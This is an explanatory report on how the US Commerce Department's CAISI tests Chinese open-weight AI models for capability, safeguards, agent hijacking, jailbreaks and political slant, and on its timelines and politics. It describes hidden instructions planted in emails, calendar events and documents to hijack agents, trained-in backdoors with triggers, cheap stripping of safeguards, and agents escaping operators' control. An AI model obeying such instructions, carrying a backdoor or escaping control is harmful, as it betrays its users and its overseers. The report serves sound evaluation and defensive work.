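# How the US Commerce Department assesses the national security risks of foreign AI models

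## Foreign AI models, open weights and the risks to be assessed

The US Commerce Department tests foreign companies' AI models and publishes the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI measures how capable a model is, how well its safeguards hold, how easily an attacker can make it act against its user, and how closely its answers follow a foreign government's positions. The foreign models it has reported on so far are mostly Chinese. Anyone can download them, so they can't be stopped at the border or recalled by their developers.

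### What weights are

A language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights, or parameters. Larger models have many billions of them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The developer then usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. When someone types a question, software breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate the answer one token at a time. The weights encode the model's programming skill, its tendency to refuse requests, its weaknesses and its political leanings. Nobody can yet reliably identify these traits by inspecting the weights, so assessors have to run the model and observe what it does.

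A developer releases an open-weight model by putting its weights on a public platform such as Hugging Face. Anyone may then copy, run and change them under a licence that is often very permissive. The developer may keep the training data and methods private, which leaves outside testers with the weights but no record of how they were produced. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publication also ends the developer's control over the weights. Other people train the model further, compress it or merge it with another, and publish the result as a derivative model.

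A model's size determines who can run it. In February 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, its weights take up about 372 gigabytes, far too much for a laptop but small enough for one well-equipped server. The smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family have about half a billion parameters and fit on a phone.

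### Three ways to use a foreign model

The simplest way to use a foreign model is the developer's own API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. Each request, including any customer records or program code it contains, goes to the developer's infrastructure. The developer chooses which version of the model replies and can filter or alter the answer before returning it. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that customers have no technical means of checking whether the model that answered is the one the developer offered.

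An American host removes the Chinese company from this exchange. A cloud provider such as Microsoft downloads the weights, runs them in its own data centres and sells access. The host can also add filters and monitors to its service. These are system-level safeguards, whereas model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. Hosting does not guarantee testing, however. Remler found that, as of June 2026, Microsoft was the only major provider to have claimed rigorous testing of a Chinese model. Researchers who later used DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure service found that it still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

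A company that self-hosts runs the downloaded model on its own or rented servers. The model provider can't see the prompts or suddenly replace the model, but it also doesn't filter the output, so the company has to build its own protections. DoorDash, the food delivery platform, described some of these to two House committees. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), DoorDash treats everything the model takes in, puts out or proposes to do as untrusted, and checks the model files against cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the developer published, but doesn't show what the developer trained into it.

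Many people use a Chinese model without choosing to. The American coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party conducted a seven-month joint investigation. They warned that companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

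### Why Chinese models are the main case

Chinese developers give away models that come close to the best, while the leading American developers mostly sell access to models whose weights they keep private. Every available measure shows wide adoption, but each counts something different. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models, records its traffic in tokens. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review in July put Chinese models' share of all the tokens OpenRouter processed, not just those from the United States, at roughly 61 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 alone handled about 33.6 trillion tokens there in the week after its release on 17 October, according to a Beijing safety group in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek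 AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. None of this traffic includes self-hosted copies, which is why the House committees thought that such data could "drastically understate" real use. Download counts include some of those copies, but one firm may download a file many times and another may never run it. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads, according to the same lawyers. They also put Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face at roughly 40 per cent, and Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had already counted more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives in March. How many American companies run these models on their own servers remains unknown.

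### The risks

The most familiar worry is that data will reach a foreign government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services, and a company that answers API requests from servers in China holds its customers' text. Storing the data outside China only partly helps because, as Remler notes, the leading Chinese developers allow data sharing within the company and promise to comply with government requests. This is evidence that the Chinese state could collect the data, but not that it has done so.

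Misuse is a danger to third parties. A capable model can help an attacker turn a software flaw into a working intrusion, or help someone with laboratory work on a pathogen. If the attacker runs the weights privately, no provider can notice the activity or close the account, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost of stripping out a model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. The evidence is firmer for the cyber risk. The committees cite public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. For biology, Remler relies mainly on test scores. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, answered 38.6 per cent of the text questions correctly in a virology test on which the human average was 22.6 per cent. He grants that nobody knows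 how well such scores predict real misuse. Developers publish little that would help. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 Chinese model releases it examined, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Developers may have run tests privately, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American developers.

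A model's weaknesses can also harm its own user. In agent hijacking, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser) obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. A related weakness is susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

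CAISI also measured political slant and found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the slant came from the weights and not from a filter on a Chinese server. A biased account of Taiwan matters in a news summary or a school lesson, but the same bias makes little difference to a stock-taking tool.

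Backdoors are harder to establish. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and one that a developer had trained into the weights would be present in every copy. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences of this sort. Uren found that part of their report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system, including American ones, may have faults that are hard to detect. He is right about detection, but the Chinese case differs in motive and legal pressure, which no test of a model measures.

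The committees compare dependence on Chinese models with dependence on Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison fits only partly, because a downloaded model keeps working even if relations with China worsen. The supplier can still withhold the next version or a favourable licence. The committees note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Remler adds that a ministry that has trained its staff and adapted its records around one model cannot switch as easily as a start-up can.

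Foreign military use differs from the other risks because it hardly depends on what American customers do. Remler cites procurement records showing that China's People's Liberation Army is adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence work. American use could matter indirectly if it adds to the cycle Luong describes, in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users.

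The way a company runs a model changes some of these risks and leaves others as they were:

| Risk | Developer's own API | American host | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching a foreign government | Yes | Not through the model; the host holds the data | Not through the model |
| Misuse for cyberattack or biological harm | Yes, but the developer can block users | Yes, but the host can filter and block users | Yes, and no provider can intervene |
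| Weak resistance to attack | Yes | Yes; the host's filters may help | Yes; the user must add defences |
| Political slant | Yes, from the weights and any added filter | Yes, from the weights | Yes, from the weights, unless further training reduces it |
| Hidden backdoor | Possible in the weights or on the server | Possible in the weights | Possible in the weights |
| Dependence on the supplier | Strong: access can end at any time | Weaker: new versions and licence terms | Weaker: new versions and licence terms |
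| Use by a foreign military | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Of the three arrangements, self-hosting therefore protects a company's trade secrets best, but it is also the most dangerous when an attacker uses it. Assessors who call a model "safe to self-host" need to specify who it is safe for.

### The CNAS framework and the case for using the models

Remler's influential framework sorts these risks into three domains: kinetic (physical force or the threat of it), cognitive (what people believe and perceive) and economic-technological (control over resources, technologies and markets). Each domain is divided by two vectors. In "state instrumentalization", the Chinese Communist Party uses AI directly. In "proliferation and dependency", the spread of Chinese models benefits the Party even if nobody in Beijing acts. This gives six categories of risk. Direct use by the state covers military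 modernisation, control of information and industrial dominance. The spread of the models covers the arming of other hostile states and groups, a lasting presence inside foreign systems, and economic leverage. Most of what CAISI can test in a downloaded model belongs to the second vector.

Remler also argues for measuring risk in absolute terms. A Chinese model that can run a cyber campaign unaided threatens the United States whether or not an American model is better at it, so a ranking that puts the model eight months behind its rivals is not enough to assess the risk. He accepts that self-hosting keeps data out of China and rules out tampering at the API, but argues that it does not contain the danger. A local copy keeps the model's ideology and its vulnerability to hijacking, and code written for a start-up today may end up with a defence contractor.

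The framework is less clear on which risks come from a model's Chinese origin and which from its open weights. Remler concedes that further training can make American open-weight models dangerous as well. The distinction matters a good deal for misuse, because an American company's refusal to use a Chinese model does not stop an attacker who has already downloaded it. Refusing the model does protect the company against slant, hijacking or a possible backdoor, and the country against dependence.

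Those who favour using the models point to their quality. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes his remark and opposes both a ban and inaction. An industry letter of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models does not mention China. The companies that the House committees questioned cited performance, cost, speed and the freedom to adapt a model to their own data. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. But price per token is an incomplete guide to cost, because models differ in how many tokens they need and how often they succeed. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance.

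Foreign companies also have reason to worry about depending on American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access to Fable returned only on 1 July, according to the National Law Review article. Nobody can cut off access to a downloaded Chinese model in this way, which gives foreign companies a strong reason to prefer one. This matters less to American companies, which also have to consider how their own government will react. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

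### Evaluating a model and restricting it

Different parts of the Commerce Department evaluate AI models and restrict their use, though news reports often confuse the two jobs. CAISI does the evaluating. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute measured, among other things, how well Moonshot's newest model could build a complete attack from a known software flaw. A poor result in such a test does not ban the model. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but it still evaluates models.

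The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the department's export controls and the ICTS rules, under which the department can prohibit dealings in technology tied to foreign adversaries. BIS can restrict a company without a CAISI test. It put Zhipu on its Entity List, which limits what others may export to a company, in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its first assessment of a Chinese model. Not all of its measures concern models. The rule that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November deals with remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also removed an older export control on model weights. That control had covered closed models and did not apply to files that anyone can download.

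Other departments can also act. The Department of Homeland Security excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies in an order made public in October 2026. A ban on all Chinese models in federal systems is so far only a recommendation by the two House committee chairmen, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

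## Who tests the models, on what authority and how fast

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in late 2023, under President Biden. It first worked on American models. The leading developers agreed to share details of their systems voluntarily, and the institute tested some models before release with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept its relationships with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

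A month later, in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House directed CAISI to research China's frontier models (the most advanced of their time) and publish evaluations of them. NIST lists other subjects that CAISI must also assess: the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security weaknesses and foreign influence that may come with an adversary's AI. This is why CAISI's first report on DeepSeek covered download counts and prices as well as hacking tests. However, the Plan calls for publication only "as appropriate", so officials can decide whether and when to release a finding.

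### What CAISI can do and what it can't demand

No law establishes CAISI. Lutnick created it by reorganising part of NIST, and a later secretary could shrink or close it in the same way. Its powers are therefore those of NIST, which does research, develops measurement methods and works with companies on standards. Congress extended this work to AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and told NIST to support voluntary standards and a framework for managing risk. Remler considers NIST's existing authority sufficient for assessing Chinese models. He is probably right, since testing a model that anyone may download requires no special powers. But NIST isn't a regulator and can't order a company to hand over documents or submit a model.

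CAISI can assess an open-weight model without the developer's involvement. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without sending any requests to Z.ai's API. CAISI can also publish results that the developer dislikes, which a tester working under contract can't always do.

CAISI can't require Z.ai to disclose its training data or the results of its internal tests. Each chapter of the GLM-5.2 report has a space for the developer's own results. Z.ai had published scores for general capability but none for cyber skills, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards, so three of the four spaces contain only a note that the developer reported nothing. Z.ai may have run these tests without publishing the results, or it may never have run them.

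CAISI also lacks access to unreleased foreign models. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. CAISI had no right to examine the model during this period, which was the last chance to make changes before the weights spread.

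American developers aren't obliged to cooperate either, and this affects the assessment of Chinese models because CAISI compares each one with reference models, which are usually American. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI used non-public versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. If the companies stopped providing these versions, CAISI could still test the Chinese models, but some of the American scores would be too low because filters would block part of the work.

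*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argued that voluntary information-sharing already faced hurdles and would probably prove insufficient as companies had more to lose from being open. It recommended that the White House science office and CAISI prepare a plan for mandatory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary approach fell short. A law imposing these requirements would secure access to the American models in the comparison. It would help less with the Chinese models, because a Chinese company that only posts files on a public platform has little reason to obey an American demand for its training records.

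### Money, staff and partners

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article calls the center "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte on 25 June 2026 that would put the center into law and authorise funding for it. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

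Partners supply some of what CAISI's budget can't cover. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI drew another cyber test from a training platform at Arizona State University and developed some of its private tests with other federal agencies. Scale AI, a partner since February 2025, has produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. CAISI also has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, covers evaluating AI during procurement, so a test result could influence a purchase without a ban.

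UK AISI, the closest foreign partner, now covers Chinese models in its publications, which Remler complained in June 2026 it had never done. In July it assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two institutes that test the same models can check each other's results if they first agree on settings and scoring.

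Some tests require secure facilities and people with security clearances. Remler argues that nobody can responsibly test in the open how much a model would help with military planning, autonomous cyberattack or the design of a biological weapon. An attacker could learn from a detailed test of that kind, and a commercial cloud provider might log the questions. The agencies with the right facilities include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. The AI Safety Institute had already set up a task force on national security testing with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security in November 2024.

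Remler wants the Energy Department to go further and set up a classified programme at the laboratories to attack and probe Chinese models. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would supply threat scenarios, CAISI would supply its test data, and the laboratories would return publishable summaries. In August 2026 NIST signed a memorandum with the Energy Department's Office of Science on AI work under the Genesis Mission, the department's AI research programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The memorandum is a step towards sharing the laboratories' resources, but it isn't evidence that they run the classified programme Remler proposed.

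### The dispute over CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him. A senior Commerce official told the news site The Information about the invitation months later. CAISI continued its work and published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May.

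CAISI also announced in May that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on evaluating AI models, which President Trump signed in June. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Analysts expected companies to worry that security officials might use the new process to delay releases. This concern applies to models submitted before release, as American companies do with CAISI, but not to Chinese models whose weights are already public.

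The order had a wider effect on CAISI's publications. About a week after Trump signed it, the Journal reported that Cairncross and others had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented the order. The center continued to test models for the government's own use. The Journal cited unnamed sources, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction when asked. A spokeswoman said only that the whole administration was working closely together. OpenAI defended CAISI and asked for it to have more resources, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow innovation, so the dispute was not simply between security officials and companies.

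Publication resumed in July. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The resumption fits the Journal's description of a temporary halt, though neither release mentions one. The GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited the text after testing ended.

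The revised Kimi K3 assessment of 12 August is the latest known CAISI report on a foreign model. Members of Congress began asking that month why the center had stopped publishing its reports, and the Associated Press wrote on 8 November that it had "stopped publishing its research". This seems to be true of its model assessments, but the center has since produced voluntary guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing.

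The center has moved closer to the White House. Its second director of the year resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs it as acting director. Its name now includes "Super Intelligence", after Trump ordered agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, none of them from the Commerce Department. A week later The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been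 asked to report to a White House office informally.

Critics of this arrangement fear that political officials could alter or soften findings to please the American AI industry. Supporters expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. With Chinese models, officials are tempted to exaggerate the faults. When CAISI published its DeepSeek assessment in 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The testers have been more even-handed, finding in later reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. The measurements in a report are therefore a better guide than the political statements issued with it. But this only helps with published results, and officials may still be able to withhold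 results they can't change.

### How long the published assessments took

CAISI has published five assessments of foreign models, all of them Chinese. The table shows the number of days from each model's release to the first publication of its results.

| Model and developer | Model released | Assessment published | Days | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, with R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 (R1) | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political slant, adoption |
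| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Capability, political slant, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Day not given; tested in April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most from the start of testing | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 (testing finished after 22) | Capability, cyber, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7 (revised after 27) | Cyber, including whether safeguards intervened |
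| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Announced 14 August 2026; weights due two weeks later | None known | – | – |

The 253 days between DeepSeek R1's release and CAISI's report make CAISI look slower than it was. CAISI was told to evaluate Chinese models in the Action Plan, six months after R1 came out, and the same report covered V3.1, which DeepSeek had released only about six weeks earlier. Remler wrote in June 2026 that the department had held back all three assessments published by then for weeks or months after the technical work was complete. That is hard to reconcile with the newest of the three, because CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May, a delay of at most a month.

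The delays have become shorter, but partly because CAISI has tested less. It published the Kimi K3 results in a week by running only cyber tests, and the overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, a standard set of 41 tasks. The DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment has no results on safeguards, hijacking or political slant. The GLM-5.2 assessment is a better guide to how long a broad assessment takes. CAISI spent 22 days running nine capability benchmarks and tests of hijacking and of cyber and biological safeguards, then took nine more days to publish.

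CAISI's three newest assessments include no results on political slant, although the Action Plan names censorship and Communist Party talking points as subjects for CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI last published such results in December 2025, for Kimi K2 Thinking. A government office choosing a model for public information can't use the newer assessments to check for slant.

CAISI's coverage of developers is also narrow. It has assessed models from three of the seven leading Chinese developers that Remler counts: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba's widely used Qwen family appears only as a comparison in the Kimi K2 Thinking report, and none of CAISI's reports focuses on a model from Baidu, MiniMax or Tencent. An American company that runs a Qwen model has no CAISI assessment of that model to consult. The results for DeepSeek are a poor substitute because models from different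 developers can fail in different ways, as the contrast between DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 on hijacking suggests.

### The proposal to publish within 72 hours

Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least the seven developers on his list, and the department would announce in advance which ones it intended to test. CAISI would use a standard set of tests, developed with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. The tests would measure at least agent hijacking, jailbreaking and political slant. Classified or confidential parts of the assessment would go to the government, and where appropriate to allies, within 96 hours. Remler wants Congress to provide at least $10–20 million a year for this work, which would double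 or triple CAISI's current budget. He also wants the commerce secretary to issue a formal directive making the deadline binding.

The argument for such speed is that people choose a model early. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drew so much traffic on OpenRouter in its first week that even a report as fast as the one on Kimi K3 would have come too late for many first-time users. A warning in the first days is also more useful than one a month later, when large organisations may already be tied to the model. But adoption isn't always so quick. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and CAISI's report after 36 days still came in time for most of the model's potential users.

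CAISI should be able to run much of Remler's minimum set in three days if it prepares. Testers would first have to download the weights, run the model on reserved servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduce one of the developer's published scores to check the installation. They could then run ready-made tests in parallel and have another model grade the answers. The number of tests is manageable. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had 30 malicious cyber requests and 30 public jailbreaks, which make 900 combinations. It also had 31 public hijacking attacks, four malicious tasks for the attacker and three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents), which make 372. The questions on political slant are also a fixed set, although checking the grading in several languages requires people as well as computers.

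It is less certain that longer tasks could be tested in three days. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes gave the model ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The institutes finished this test and ExploitBench within a week, so three days might be enough with more servers, but testers would have little time to repeat a failed run or read through what the model had done.

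Other tests can't be prepared in advance because they depend on the model. CAISI has an automated system that tries a hijacking attack and uses the result to improve the next one, searching for weaknesses specific to the model. Testers repeat the search several times to see how much the result varies. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so a 72-hour report that used only those attacks would have given it a perfect score. But when attacks were developed for it, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed American models were.

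CAISI's automated biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. Specialists would have to judge that, and they can't do it properly over a weekend. Searching for backdoors and testing whether a model's safeguards or political slant survive further training also take more than a weekend.

The strict deadline therefore works better for reporting vulnerabilities than for showing that a model is safe. If a known attack takes over a model in most attempts, further testing is unlikely to reverse the finding, and users should hear about it at once. If the known attacks fail, CAISI has learned very little about what a determined attacker could do. A 72-hour report could responsibly warn people against using a model for a particular purpose, but it couldn't clear the model for that purpose. A hurried buyer might well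 read an absence of warnings as clearance.

Haste also causes testing errors. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the scores were 5–10 per cent lower until the testers used a special prompt from Z.ai. A team with three days might have missed the prompt and published a score that was too low. CAISI's full report also gives GLM-5.2 a different ExploitBench score (21.4 per cent) from the Kimi K3 assessment (24 per cent), which does not explain the difference. NIST called the Kimi K3 results preliminary and revised the page 20 days later.

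A fixed, public set of tests would gradually lose its value, because developers could train their models to pass it. CAISI has some evidence that models do worse on unfamiliar tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it looked about eight months behind. The gap may instead exist because DeepSeek chose tests that suited its model. Either way, the department should publish what the standard set measures and how it scores the results, but keep many of the questions secret and replace them from time to time.

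The workload would also be uneven. Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba all released new models within a few weeks around the Lunar New Year in February 2026. CAISI would need enough servers and staff for the busiest week of the year and would underuse them in quieter weeks. The extra $10–20 million might pay for this, but Remler doesn't break the sum down into staff, computing and test development, so Congress would have to ask for a proper estimate. He is least convincing on the classified parts, because an extra 24 hours is very little time to move a model onto a secure system, run tests that other agencies have designed and get the results approved for sharing with allies.

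The rule would also have to define "release". Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, and Z.ai planned a similar gap for GLM-5.3. If the deadline runs from the first public access, the assessment can appear before anyone can download the model, as the one on Kimi K3 did. But the testers then can't simply run their own copy. CAISI and UK AISI said they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. If the deadline runs from the publication of the weights, the testers can run the model themselves, but people may already have been using it for weeks.

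A two-stage deadline would meet most of these objections. CAISI could publish the results of its ready-made tests within three days of first getting usable access, marked as preliminary and with a list of what it hasn't tested. A full report could follow about a month after the weights are released, roughly as it did with GLM-5.2. Remler says that even a preliminary evaluation would be better than none, so he might accept this compromise. The larger obstacle is political, because a directive from the commerce secretary would bind CAISI but not the White House officials who reportedly stopped publication in June.

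## Obtaining the model and setting up a fair test

Two teams can get different scores from the same model if they run it differently. Many set-up errors make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake when assessing what an attacker could do with it. CAISI described its set-up for GLM-5.2 in enough detail for others to follow most of it.

### Running the model on the tester's own servers

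CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, rather than through Z.ai's API or an outside host. A test through the developer's API measures its service, including any filters, rather than the model files that people download. CAISI warns that results from the APIs may differ, especially for security and safeguards. Testing through the API could also let the developer read the questions, some of which CAISI wants to keep secret.

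Outside hosts cause a different problem. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On two mathematics tests, the six services that ran a compressed or "turbo" version averaged lower scores than those running the model at full precision, by 5.5 points on MATH-500 and 9 points on AIME-25. A tester who used one of the six might attribute the lower scores to the model itself rather than to the version the host ran.

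A tester who self-hosts the model avoids these problems but can introduce new ones. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that work together on AI testing, warns that a self-hosted model may be degraded. Causes include compression, bugs in the software that runs the model, and a wrong chat template (the format that separates the user's words from the model's). These faults are hard to detect from average scores.

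CAISI had less control over the American models because their weights are private. It used them through cloud APIs and had to rely on the companies to run them properly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's record links to the model's Hugging Face page but gives no version number or hash. If Z.ai later replaced the files there, another tester couldn't be sure of testing the same model.

### Choosing the precision

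Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits each. This saves memory but rounds the weights, which can make the model less capable. GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at eight.

CAISI tested an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2, known as FP8, instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to users. The evidence for this was a listing on OpenRouter, not a statement from Z.ai. The results therefore describe the version that most customers probably use. However, an attacker with enough hardware could run the 16-bit version, so an assessor also needs to know how much ability the model loses when compressed.

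Running a model at lower numerical precision usually reduces its scores only slightly. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that eight-bit versions of five models stayed within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Four-bit versions lost up to 1.43 points on MMLU and about four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the effect depends on the model. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), FP8, an eight-bit format, did not hurt the performance of Qwen3 models of several sizes but did hurt that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The larger losses in *Token Arena* may partly reflect other changes that the hosts made to save money.

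The evidence closest to CAISI's cyber tests comes from *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), in which models tried to reproduce known software flaws. In four of five comparisons, the compressed and original versions differed by at most one successful run. In the fifth, the compressed version had four more, which may be chance. The paper also suggests that compression may disturb a model's protective habits before it affects its reasoning, and a short quiz would not reveal this. In two of its three runs on one task, an FP8 model tried an input that never returned, which blocked its command line until the test software ended the run.

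### Settings and the developer's own scores

CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends for how much text the model can take in and produce, how random its word choices are, which standing instructions it receives and how long it reasons before answering. A tester who sets the output limit too low may cut the model off before it reaches an answer. A security assessment should measure what a model can do at its best. Developers have good reason to recommend settings that show this, so the results are closer to the model's best performance than to its everyday performance.

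The Z.ai prompt that raised mathematics scores by 5–10 per cent asks only for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. It gives no help with the mathematics, so part of the gain may have come from making answers easier for the grading software to find. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 per cent on the three mathematics tests, about level with the American models. A loss of even 5 per cent would have put it behind every other model in CAISI's table.

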